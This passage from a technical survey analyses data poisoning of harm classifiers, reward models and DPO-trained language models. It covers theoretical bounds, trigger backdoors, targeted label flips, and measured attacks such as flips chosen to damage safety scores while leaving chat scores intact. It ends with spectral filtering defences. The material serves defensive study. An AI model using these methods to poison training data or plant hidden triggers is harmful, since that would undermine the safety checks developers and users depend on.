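where m is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and s their similarity to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with m = 5,000 and s = 1, L rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. However much clean data there is, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/m), so the attacker still needs a minimum count. In the experiment with 100,000 clean examples, that was about 500.

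The effect also appeared in a small digit classifier. Adding 9,000 clean images to 500 poisoned ones raised the trigger's success rate from 10% to 61% on digits that were never poisoned. Unrelated clean data generally had little or no effect, and in very diluted datasets, more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor. The language-model experiments cover only two small models, so the size of the effect in a production classifier is unknown. But harm classifiers normally train on harmful and harmless examples in similar formats, the kind of contrast that strengthened these backdoors. A developer who tests a contributor's batch by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

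### Whether the fraction-based bounds still hold

None of these results contradicts the fraction-based bounds. In *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a harm classifier with 1% of its training set poisoned missed most harmful requests that carried a chosen feature. At η = 1%, the ERM bound allows an overall error of about 1.01%, and a classifier can stay within that bound while misclassifying nearly every request of a sufficiently rare kind.

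The experiments show that a developer can't dilute every attack by collecting more honest data, though people might conclude otherwise from the bounds. More honest data does dilute an attack on boundary cases if it includes those cases in the usual proportion and the attacker's contribution stays the same. It doesn't dilute an attack that uses a trigger honest data hardly ever contains. In the running example, an attacker with 1,000 of the 100,000 examples has fewer than the 2,000 additions that would tie the boundary cases, but more than ten times as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn a trigger.

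The theory doesn't yet predict how many examples a trigger needs. The number that Manoj and Blum show to be sufficient grows with d, which is normally larger for larger models, yet 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million parameters and for models with 13 billion. Until a theory explains this, developers can only estimate the number by experiment, separately for each kind of behaviour and training method.

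## Attacks aimed at one known input

An attacker who has one particular prompt ready before training doesn't need a trigger. It is enough if the finished classifier gets that prompt wrong. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study this attack under the name instance-targeted poisoning. One of their examples is a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the bank's model approves that one application. They define the attack as a game:

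1. Chance draws n training records and one target input, with its correct label, from the distribution D.
2. The attacker sees all of them and replaces up to a share η of the training records with anything.
3. The learner trains on the result without knowing which input is the target.
4. The attacker wins if the learned rule gets the target wrong.

The learner's error in this game is the probability that the attacker can win, which equals the share of clean inputs whose classification the attacker could flip using a different corrupted dataset for each one. The untargeted limits of η/(1 − η) and 2η are much lower because a single corrupted dataset must cause all the errors in that setting.

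### Why the error grows with the VC dimension

Consider first the realizable case, where some rule in the learner's class labels every input correctly. Suppose the clean data contain d = 1,000 different, equally common prompts, and the class contains a rule for every possible labeling of them. Knowing one prompt's label then doesn't help predict another's, so the learner can rely only on the target's own records.

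The target is then a region with mass p = 1/d, and the tie point for flipped labels, p/2, becomes

η = 1/(2d)

which is 0.05% here, or 50 flips in a dataset of 100,000 records. An untargeted attacker with the same 50 flips could also spoil one prompt, for an overall error of 0.1%. The targeted attacker does no more damage to the finished model, but can choose any of the 1,000 prompts. The learner can only guess on the target, so its error in the game is about 50%.

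An attacker with a smaller budget, such as η = 0.01%, or 10 records, can still cause errors on rare prompts. If 999 rare prompts appear 20 times each and one common prompt makes up the other 80% of the data, 10 flips are enough to tie the labels on any one rare prompt. A random target is rare about 20% of the time, and the learner then has to guess, so the error is about 10%, or dη. This calculation ignores chance variation in the counts. Hanneke and colleagues account for it and prove that, for any nontrivial class, some distribution forces an error of at least dη/32, or 1% if that is smaller. The bound also holds for randomised learners.

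They also give a learner whose error is at most of order dη. It splits the data into about 7ηn parts, trains one rule on each, and answers by majority vote. The attacker can make only ηn changes, so it can corrupt at most about a seventh of the parts. A good learner trained on 1/(7η) clean examples has an expected error of at most 7dη, so the chance that a sixth or more of the uncorrupted rules get the target wrong is at most six times that, or 42dη. Otherwise, the corrupted rules and the mistaken uncorrupted ones together cast fewer than a third of the votes, and the majority is right.

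The two proofs establish how the error grows with d and η, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 1,300. For d = 1,000 and a single corrupted record among 100,000, the upper bound guarantees only an error below 42%. A developer who wants one linear rule instead of a vote gets a much weaker guarantee, 20d³η. For d = 1,000, that bound is below 100% only if the attacker controls less than one record in 20 billion. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether the d³ factor is necessary.

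### When honest labels conflict

The bounds so far assume that honest labels never contradict each other. The agnostic case drops this assumption. The poisoned coin problem is a simple version of this case with only one input. For example, a prompt may be harmful from some users and harmless from others, so that a share p of its honest labels are "harmful". The target is one more occurrence of the prompt, with its own label. Without an attacker, the best strategy is to always predict the more common label, which is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The attacker knows the target's label and may change a share η of the training labels.

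An attacker can raise the error of a learner that follows the majority from 50% to nearly 100%. If 100,000 labels are evenly split on average, the number of "harmful" labels has a standard deviation of about 158. An attacker with η = 1% can flip 1,000 labels, which is enough to decide the majority almost every time.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has such a weak point. Any sensible learner answers "harmless" when all labels are harmless and "harmful" when all are harmful. As p rises from 0 to 1, the probability that it answers "harmful" moves continuously from 0 to 1, so it equals one half at some p. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that, for nearly every dataset drawn at that p, changing at most about √(n ln 2n) of the n labels can reverse the answer. That is about 1,100 labels out of 100,000 (1.1%), or 13,000 out of 10 million (0.13%). The share of labels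 the attacker needs to change therefore falls as the dataset grows.

The weak point depends on the learner's threshold. A classifier that blocks a prompt once 20% of its labels are "harmful" has its weak point near p = 20%, where an attacker can raise the error from 20% to almost 100%. Deterministic learners still do well where honest labels rarely conflict. Hanneke and colleagues describe one whose error is at most a constant times the best possible clean error, plus a term of order dη. They show that no deterministic learner can achieve a constant below 2.

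### What randomness adds

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomised learners avoid this failure. For the coin problem, a learner can draw about 1/η labels at random and follow their majority. The table compares sample sizes for 100,000 labels and η = 1%. The figures are approximate calculations, not published results.

| Labels drawn | Error under attack, honest labels split 50 to 50 | Error without attack, honest labels split 60 to 40 |
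|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 48% |
| 100 | 58% | 40.4% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 40% |
| All 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 40% |

The best possible errors without an attacker are 50% and 40%. A sample of 100 contains only about one flipped label, which rarely decides the vote, but the sample is usually large enough to identify the more common label. The excess error over the best possible clean error is of order √η.

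No learner can do much better. When η = 1%, √η is 10%, and a learner that works well on clean data must go from mostly answering "harmless" at p = 40% to mostly answering "harmful" at p = 60%. That range contains ten steps of 2 percentage points, so the probability of answering "harmful" must rise by roughly 10 percentage points in at least one of them. If p is in the middle of that step, the attacker can make the data look as if they came from either end, and picks the end that makes the wrong answer more likely. This adds about 5 percentage points to the error.

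With d equally common prompts, the target has a 1/d share of the records, so the attacker can corrupt a share dη of the target's records. The excess error is then of order √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 1,000 and one corrupted record in 100,000, dη is 1% and √(dη) is 10%, so conflicting honest labels make the problem much harder. In the proof, each prompt's p is drawn independently at random so that the learner cannot infer the target's p from the other prompts. Chornomaz and colleagues also show that a single fixed distribution can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

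### A learner that favours low training error without insisting on it

Drawing a small sample works for one prompt, but a rule trained on a small sample may change a great deal when a few records change. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore use a different learner for larger classes. It picks each rule h with probability proportional to

e^(−t × training error of h), with t = √(ln m / η)

where m is the number of rules. Changing a share η of the records changes any rule's training error by at most η, so no rule's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2tη). A larger t brings the learner closer to ERM and makes it easier to manipulate, while a smaller t makes it pick bad rules more often. The chosen t balances the two, and both costs are then of order √(η ln m).

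The coin problem has two rules, "always harmful" and "always harmless", so at η = 1%, t is about 8.3. If honest labels are evenly split, the attacker can change the two training errors to 49% and 51%. The learner then picks the wrong rule 54% of the time, while ERM picks it almost always. However, the learner has a higher error on clean data. If honest labels are split 60 to 40, it picks the worse rule about 16% of the time, so its error is 43% instead of 40%.

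Classes with infinitely many rules need a preliminary step. The learner draws a small random set of records and keeps one rule for each way the class can label them. With d = 1,000 and one corrupted record in 100,000, it draws 5,000 records from half of the data, so it includes the corrupted one at most 10% of the time. However, the number of rules it keeps could have more than 1,100 digits, so the method shows what is possible in principle but is not a practical algorithm. The published upper bound on the excess error, 36√(dη) × ln(e/(dη)), also has a large constant. For d = 1,000, it falls below 100% only if the attacker controls less than about one record in 230 million. The published lower bound is √(dη)/36.

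If the attacker sees the learner's random bits before corrupting the data, the learner that draws 100 labels is in effect deterministic, because the attacker can put all the flips among those 100. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any randomised learner can be converted into one that keeps its guarantee even when the attacker sees the bits. The converted learner draws one number r between 0 and 1 and answers "harmful" if r is at most the original learner's probability of answering "harmful". If an attack lowers that probability from 50% to 46%, the answer changes only when r lies between 0.46 and 0.50, which happens 4% of the time. An attacker who sees r can tell whether the attack will work, but the chance that it works is still 4%.

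The guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses the target before seeing r. An attacker who saw r first would look for a prompt whose probability is just above it. A developer using this method would therefore need a new r for every training run.

### What the bounds say about a large classifier

For the linear probe with d = 4,001, a share of 1/(2d) is between 12 and 13 labels in 100,000. For a fine-tuned language model, d is probably so large that the formula gives less than one record and both upper bounds exceed 100%.

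The lower bounds do not show that one false label can flip the classification of any prompt in a real classifier, because they use d inputs with unrelated labels. Real prompts resemble one another, so honest examples of similar prompts also affect how the model treats the target. A useful estimate must account for how much the rest of the data reveals about a particular input.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes such an estimate. It conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs k clean examples to get an input right, no defence on a training set of N examples can tolerate more than about N/k poisoned ones for that input. With 1,000 unrelated prompts, a learner needs about 1,000 examples to see the target once, so the limit for a training set of 100,000 is around 100 poisoned examples, the same order of magnitude as the 50 flips above. A pretrained model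 that gets a prompt right after 100 examples would have a limit of around 1,000, however large its VC dimension. By this estimate, unusual prompts that take many examples to learn are the easiest to attack.

The conjecture gives only an upper limit on how much poisoning a learner can tolerate, so ordinary training may tolerate far less. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that the proof covers only two special cases. It also warns against using the conjecture to predict untargeted damage, because the poison that flips the prediction on one input may not work together with the poison that flips it on another.

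### How unevenly hard real inputs are to attack

Image experiments by Xu and colleagues show that some targets are much easier to attack than others. Their attacker knows the training data and the network's design, and alters training images in ways people cannot see while leaving the labels correct. They attacked 100 pictures of aeroplanes, aiming for each of nine wrong classes and repeating every attack eight times with 1% of the data altered. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average. About 59% of them succeeded every time, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of the attempts. Attacks succeeded more often on inputs that models trained on unaltered data had classified inconsistently during training.

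With smaller budgets, the differences grew. The next table gives success rates on pictures of dogs, using a training set of 50,000 images.

| Images altered | Share of training data | Most consistently classified targets | Least consistently classified targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 26% | 66% |
| 125 | 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 500 | 1% | 96% | 99% |

Altering more of the data did not always make an attack succeed. In a separate test on ten of the most consistently classified images, the success rate was 64% with 1% of the data altered and 73% with 5%.

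Some of the apparent vulnerability could be ordinary error. For 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, a clean model already assigned the image to that class. But the gap remained when Xu and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained network and chose targets that every clean model had classified correctly at the end of training. One attack succeeded on 50% of the consistently classified targets and 95% of the others, while a weaker attack succeeded on 1% and 28%. A low success rate therefore cannot establish that a target is safe, because the attack may simply be weak.

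A developer could use consistency across training runs to choose prompts for extra checks, but it is a rough guide. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with attack success was −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. The finished model's confidence could not replace this measure, because two groups of images both had an average confidence above 99.8%, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other.

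### How many labels flip a linear classifier's answer

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a target's robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear rule fits all the resulting labels and gives the target the attacker's label. The paper proves that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly on every large dataset. It computes upper and lower bounds instead.

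One way to get an upper limit on how many labels an attacker must change is to add many copies of the target with the attacker's label, train a linear rule, and count the original labels it contradicts. Across 15 datasets, the average ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. In one case, changing two labels among 1,404 handwritten digits made a linear rule classify a particular 0 as a 4.

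These percentages can greatly overstate how safe a target is, because they include every label that a linear rule would get wrong anyway. In a dataset of forum posts labelled for hate speech, the average was 1,072 of 9,632 labels, but the standard deviation between targets was only 16, so most of those labels probably have nothing to do with the target.

A comparison with an older method supports this reading. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) estimates how much each label change would move the model's prediction on the target, and uses those estimates to choose which labels to change. The method requires knowledge of the model and its training objective, and it does not find a successful set of changes for every target. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues also retrained classifiers on the changed labels to measure how often the target got the attacker's label.

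| Dataset | Training labels | Changes by the newer method | Success after retraining | Changes by the older method (share of targets where it found a set) | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 11 | 17% | 227 (8%) | 4% |
| Film reviews, word features | 6,920 | 1,758 | 99% | 67 (100%) | 61% |
| Hate speech, BERT features | 9,632 | 891 | 54% | 593 (96%) | 49% |
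| Loan applications | 11,200 | 3,548 | 93% | 42 (60%) | 46% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 33% | 7,013 (19%) | 7% |

For film reviews, the older method changed about 1% of the labels and succeeded 61% of the time, while the newer one changed 25%. For the digits, by contrast, a linear rule that gives the attacker's answer exists after about 11 changes on average, but training usually finds a different rule.

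Of these datasets, the hate-speech data most resemble a harm classifier's data. With 768 BERT features, d is 769, and the example with equally common, unrelated prompts would need only about six flips in a dataset of this size. The older method changed 593 labels on average, nearly a hundred times as many, and the attack worked about half the time. Real targets in this dataset therefore seem much harder to flip than the worst case, at least for this method.

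The lower limits prove almost none of that resistance. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues computed them by splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly, and adding up the results. For hate speech with BERT features, the average lower limit was 0.1 labels. For census income it was 87, but the median was zero, and only 5% of targets had a lower limit above 500.

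## Reward models: how flipped comparisons change what is learned

The simplest way to corrupt a reward model's training data is to flip a comparison by recording the losing answer as the winner. Honest annotators also produce many such reversals. The harm from a flip depends on how another model later uses the reward model's scores.

### Honest comparisons already disagree

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, honest annotators sometimes pick the worse answer, more often when the two answers have similar rewards. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, all with the same reward gap between the two answers, and an attacker flips 100 of those that favour the better answer. The figures below are calculations from the formula, not published results.

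| True reward gap | Honest records that favour the worse answer | Standard deviation of that number | Gap the model learns after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,950 | 50 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 2,689 | 44 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 474 | 21 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 67 | 8 | 4.08 |

When two answers are nearly equal in quality, 100 flipped comparisons reverse their order, yet this is only two standard deviations of ordinary chance variation. When the score gap is 5, the same number of flips is twelve standard deviations. The order stays the same, but the learned gap shrinks by 0.92. Flips are therefore hard to detect when the answers are nearly equal, but change the scores more when the answers differ greatly in quality.

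Detection is harder in practice than the table suggests, because a developer has to estimate the true gap from the same corrupted records. Many datasets also contain each pair only once, so a single reversal between close answers is no more suspicious than a minority vote on a contested harm label.

### How optimisation magnifies an error

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a language model, called the policy, against the reward model's scores. The policy maximises its average reward minus β times its divergence from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference. The best policy under this objective is

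π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model's probability for the answer, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward appears in an exponent, so a moderate error in it can change a probability enormously.

In a hypothetical example, all answers to a prompt are equally good, and the reference model gives one of them a probability of 1 in 10,000. Among 100,000 comparisons between sampled answers, about 20 include this rare answer, and it wins about 10 of those. If an attacker flips five of its losses, it has 15 wins and 5 losses. A reward model that scores it separately then rates it ln 3, or about 1.1, above the rest. With β = 0.1, training on this reward multiplies the answer's weight by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raises its probability from 0.01% to 86%. The attacker has changed only 0.005% of the comparisons. Testing the reward model on answers sampled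 from the reference model would hardly ever reveal the error, because the sample would hardly ever include this answer.

With β = 1, the probability would rise only to 0.03%. Chance alone would also give the rare answer at least 15 wins about 2% of the time, so strong optimisation can exploit random noise as well as poisoned comparisons. A real reward model scores an answer partly by its similarity to other answers, which can correct such errors or spread them. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), poisoned reward models strongly favoured the planted answers over answers that people had preferred, although the training data never compared the two directly.

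Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved how costly this concentration can be. Their learner has a fixed dataset of situations, actions and numerical rewards, of which an attacker may replace a share η. The learner's policy takes H actions in a row, and d features describe each combination of situation and action. No algorithm can guarantee, with probability above one quarter, that its policy's total reward falls short of the best possible by less than the order of

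dHη

For the proof, suppose there are d separate combinations. The least common one accounts for at most 1/d of the data, so an attacker who concentrates all the corruption there can raise its average reward by about dη. If another action is truly better by dη/2, it now looks worse by dη/2. The data would look the same if the first action really were better, so in one of these two cases the learner loses dη/2 at every step. With d = 1,000, η = 0.01% and rewards between 0 and 1, that loss is 0.05 per step.

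The attacker needs to change only the rewards, and the limit holds even if the learner chose how often to sample each combination. Zhang and colleagues also give learners whose losses grow with d and η at nearly the same rate as this limit. In ordinary classification, the unavoidable overall error is about η or 2η, whatever d is. The product dη appeared earlier for attacks on one known input, where the attacker also concentrates on a small part of the data. Here the attacker doesn't need to know which input will matter later, because optimisation leads the policy to the overrated action. The theorem covers numerical rewards, so it suggests but does not prove the same limit for comparisons.

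### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to skip the reward model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, restate the derivation, which begins by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward:

r(answer) = β ln(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + β ln Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

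P(A beats B) = σ(β ln(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B) / π_ref(B)))

DPO adjusts the policy until this formula fits the recorded comparisons as well as possible. The developer no longer needs reinforcement learning, but has no separate reward model to inspect before the comparisons affect the policy.

### One flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector

The effect of a flip is easiest to calculate for a linear reward model, in which an answer's reward is φ·ψ, a weighted sum of its features ψ. Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's, so the reward gap is z = φ·v. Training moves the weights φ against the gradient, the vector of slopes of the training loss, until the gradient is zero.

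- Before the flip, the comparison adds −ln σ(z) to the loss and −σ(−z)v to the gradient.
- After the flip, it adds −ln σ(−z) to the loss and σ(z)v to the gradient.

The gradient changes by (σ(z) + σ(−z))v. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the change is v whatever the current weights are.

The same identity holds for log-linear DPO, where the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(θ·ψ). The gap z is then β(θ·v − b), where b is the logarithm of how much likelier the reference model finds the winner than the loser. One flip changes the gradient by

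βv

The length of this shift is β times the distance between the two answers' features, so flips between answers with very different features push the model harder. A developer can calculate this push for every comparison before training, without knowing which ones are false. If all the pairs in the table above had the same feature difference, 100 flips would push equally hard in every row, but the learned gap would still move further in the lower rows because the loss is flatter where honest annotators nearly all agree.

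Two answers can also have very different features but similar rewards, such as a long, formal answer and a short, casual one of the same quality. Flipping the comparison between them strongly affects what the reward model learns, but the flip looks like ordinary disagreement. Checking only the comparisons that contradict a large reward gap would miss it.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested high-impact flips in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They trained a log-linear policy on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, after flipping the 30% with the largest feature distances. The resulting policy had a divergence of 0.155 from the one trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. Leaving out the 30% of comparisons with the largest distances reduced the divergence to 0.018, but those were exactly the flipped ones,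 so the test favoured the defence. The researchers call 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

For neural networks, the shift is still exact at each point in training, but it changes as the network changes, so Yang and colleagues do not extend their guarantees to neural policies. For reward models, the identity covers only how the scores are fitted. The effect on the final policy also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

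### The smallest number of flips

The identity gives a lower bound on the number of flips needed to impose a chosen policy with parameters θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, summed over all comparisons. Training on the flipped data can end at θ† only if the shifts from the flips cancel g†. Yang and colleagues assume that every feature vector has a length of at most 1, so v has a length of at most 2 and each shift a length of at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

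‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. If the attacker accepts a remaining gradient of length s, the numerator falls by s.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons each contain a refusal with the feature 1 and a compliant answer with the feature −1, and honest annotators preferred the refusal 900 times. The attacker wants the policy to stay at the reference model, as if the comparisons had shown no preference. At the reference model, every comparison has z = 0 and adds a gradient of length ½ × β × 2 = β. The gradients from the 900 and the other 100 point in opposite directions, so ‖g†‖ is 800β, and the bound is 800β/(2β) = 400 flips. Flipping 400 of the 900 leaves 500 comparisons on each side, so the bound is exact here.

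If the features were ½ and −½, the gradient would be half as long and the bound would fall to 200, but the attacker would still need 400 flips. The bound is too low whenever the flipped answers differ less than the features allow.

A small β may not protect the policy from flipped comparisons. It reduces the effect of each flip, but in the example it reduces the effect of the honest comparisons by the same factor, so β cancels out. β matters when something else also constrains the policy, such as a separate penalty for moving away from the reference parameters.

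Yang and colleagues also prove a stronger bound for flips that push in different directions. Let μ be the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. If each shift has a length of at most 2β, the number of flips K must satisfy

K + μK(K − 1) ≥ (‖g†‖ / (2β))²

The simple bound gives 40 flips, while this one gives 88 for μ = 0.2 and 1,600 for μ = 0. However, a single pair of nearly parallel shifts anywhere in the dataset brings μ close to 1 and the bound back to about 40. Real preference data has many similar refusals, so it would probably contain such a pair.

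These are minimums for one exact target, which may be unreachable with any number of flips. But an attacker who only wants the policy to comply with one kind of request would accept many different targets, and needs only enough flips to reach the one that requires the fewest.

### Adding comparisons to impose a policy

An outside attacker usually has to add comparisons to the data. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many added comparisons are needed to bring the policy within a chosen distance of a target policy in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They assume that rewards are linear or policies are log-linear, and that the attacker knows the data, the learner and the reference model and can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

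For RLHF with a reference model and single answers to prompts, an attacker never needs more than about

3.6 × (λR² + 2NR)

additions. Here N is the number of clean comparisons, R is the length of a reward weight vector that would produce the target policy, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With N = 100,000 and R = λ = 1, this is about 718,000 additions, or 88% of the final dataset. The result proves that the attack is possible, but a much smaller one might work.

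For DPO, Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound as well. If D is the distance between the target's parameters and the reference model's, and λ penalises moving away from the reference, the attacker needs at least about

3.6 × λD² − N

additions, ignoring the tolerance around the target. With no clean data, λ = 1 and D = 10, that is about 360, and in this case an attack of about that size is also sufficient. With 100,000 clean comparisons, the bound is negative and rules nothing out.

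This weakness also affects their conclusion that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. The argument divides the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF, so it is informative only when the clean dataset is small or the target is very far away.

The theorems prove that a number of additions proportional to N is sufficient for the attacker, though Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that it is necessary. For DPO, the gradient argument can show necessity too. Each added comparison contributes a gradient of length at most 2β, so an attacker who wants the exact target needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) additions. As honest data grow without changing in composition, g† grows in proportion to N, and so does this minimum. The minimum comes from a short calculation, not a published theorem. In the example with 1,000 comparisons,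 it is 400, while a tie takes 800 additions, twice the number of flips needed.

### Measured effects on reward models

The clearest recent measurements on reward models come from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons from two public safety datasets, and flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the comparisons. The table shows scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. On clean data, the smaller model scored 92.3 for safety and 89.4 for chat, and the larger one scored 94.9 and 89.1.

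| Model | Comparisons flipped | Safety, η = 0.5% | Safety, η = 5% | Chat, η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 1 billion | Largest reward gaps | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 1 billion | Largest safety differences | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 3 billion | Random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 3 billion | Largest reward gaps | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 3 billion | Largest safety differences | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

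About 510 well-chosen flips lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points, while 5,100 random ones did not lower it. Flipping the comparisons with the largest safety differences left the chat score intact, so a developer who tested only general quality would not have noticed the damage. The attacker in this experiment was effectively an insider, with access to the whole dataset and a reward model trained on clean data. Shi and colleagues did not train policies against the reward models, so the results cover only the reward models themselves.

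### Measured effects on policies

Most experiments on policies use DPO and a hidden trigger. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to make DPO models behave harmfully. They reported that backdoors required at least 4% with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers use with a reward model. This need not contradict the theory that DPO can be harder to poison, because a backdoor changes behaviour on a few inputs, whereas the attacker in that theory has to impose an entire policy.

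*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models trained with DPO. One experiment corrupted 3% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, so that models would mention a chosen name after a trigger. Averaged over four names, such mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in the least affected model and by 82 in the most affected. Larger models were not reliably less vulnerable. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rise was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly less affected.

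Another experiment corrupted 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on four qualities. With a trigger, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty scores fell by at most 12. Without the trigger, average scores stayed within about 2 points of clean models' scores. The training method made a modest difference. On HH-RLHF, the average damage to Llama 2 7B was 30 points with DPO and 23 with the most resistant of four alternatives. A DPO variant designed for random label noise hardly helped.

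Fu and colleagues also varied the corrupted share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly linearly with the share. Their own curves seem to contradict their inference that even minimal poisoning can change behaviour substantially. For one name and Llama 3 8B, the fitted frequency is 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The fits are also unreliable. For Qwen1.5-14B and the same name, the fitted frequency at a share of 3% is about 6%, but the measured rise was 65 percentage points.

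A policy can learn to rank a planted answer above the alternative and still rarely generate it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs on HH-RLHF with 10% of the comparisons poisoned, where the attack had only limited success on new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO trains the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the policy can do this while both answers remain improbable. Measuring which of two answers a model ranks higher can therefore overstate how often it would generate the planted one.

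*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with rewards from fixed rules has no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. A program can check whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests, but no simple rule can determine whether an answer about chemistry is harmful, so developers still need human or AI judgments for that.

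## Robust statistics: filtering corrupted examples in training

A developer who suspects poisoning can try to find the false examples and delete them. Statisticians have worked on this since the 1960s, mainly by studying the simpler problem of estimating the average of a set of points when an attacker controls a share η of them. The best solutions also apply to linear classifiers and, with weaker guarantees, to other models trained by gradient descent.

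### Why averages and medians fail

For the linear probe from the earlier examples, each prompt is a point with d = 4,000 coordinates, one per activation, so d is almost equal to the probe's VC dimension. There are 100,000 examples, and η is 1%. The clean points follow a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and independent coordinates, each with variance 1. The numbers for this example are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from published results.

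An attacker can move the plain average any distance with a single false point placed far enough away. The developer can delete such extreme points, but honest points are themselves about √d, or 63, from the mean, because small deviations in 4,000 coordinates add up. The attacker can therefore place all the false points 63 from the mean in the same direction. Their distance looks normal, but they move the average by η√d, or 0.63.

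Taking the median of each coordinate separately keeps the error in each one small, but the total error can grow with √d, where d is the number of coordinates. In one dimension, false points that all lie on one side move the median by only about 0.0127. But an attacker can cause that error in all 4,000 coordinates at once, which puts the whole estimate off by 0.0127 × √4,000, or about 0.80. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) explains that the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, also grows with √d. The Tukey median, which takes every possible direction into account, avoids this growth but is NP-hard to compute.

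### How the spectral filter works

False points can move the average far only if many of them lie in roughly the same direction, and this increases the variance in that direction. If a share η of the points lies at distance L in that direction, the average shifts by ηL, while the variance rises by about ηL². A shift of s therefore adds about s²/η to the variance, which a developer can measure.

| Distance of the false points from the mean | Shift of the average | Variance in their direction |
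|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.63 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.24 |

In a clean sample of this size, chance alone raises the variance in the most variable direction from 1 to about 1.44. False points at a distance of 63 or 10 therefore stand out. Those at a distance of 5 do not, but they barely move the average.

The spectral filter repeats three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
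2. If the variance there is close to what clean data would show, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, delete the points that lie furthest out in that direction and start again.

The filter may leave many false points in place, but if they lie in random directions, their effects on the mean largely cancel, so the developer does not need to find them.

Step 3 also deletes some honest points. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, a survey by Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), describes a version that chooses the cut-off at random and, in expectation, deletes at least as many false points as honest ones. With 1,000 false points in the data, this version would delete at most about 1,000 honest ones on average.

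### What the filter guarantees

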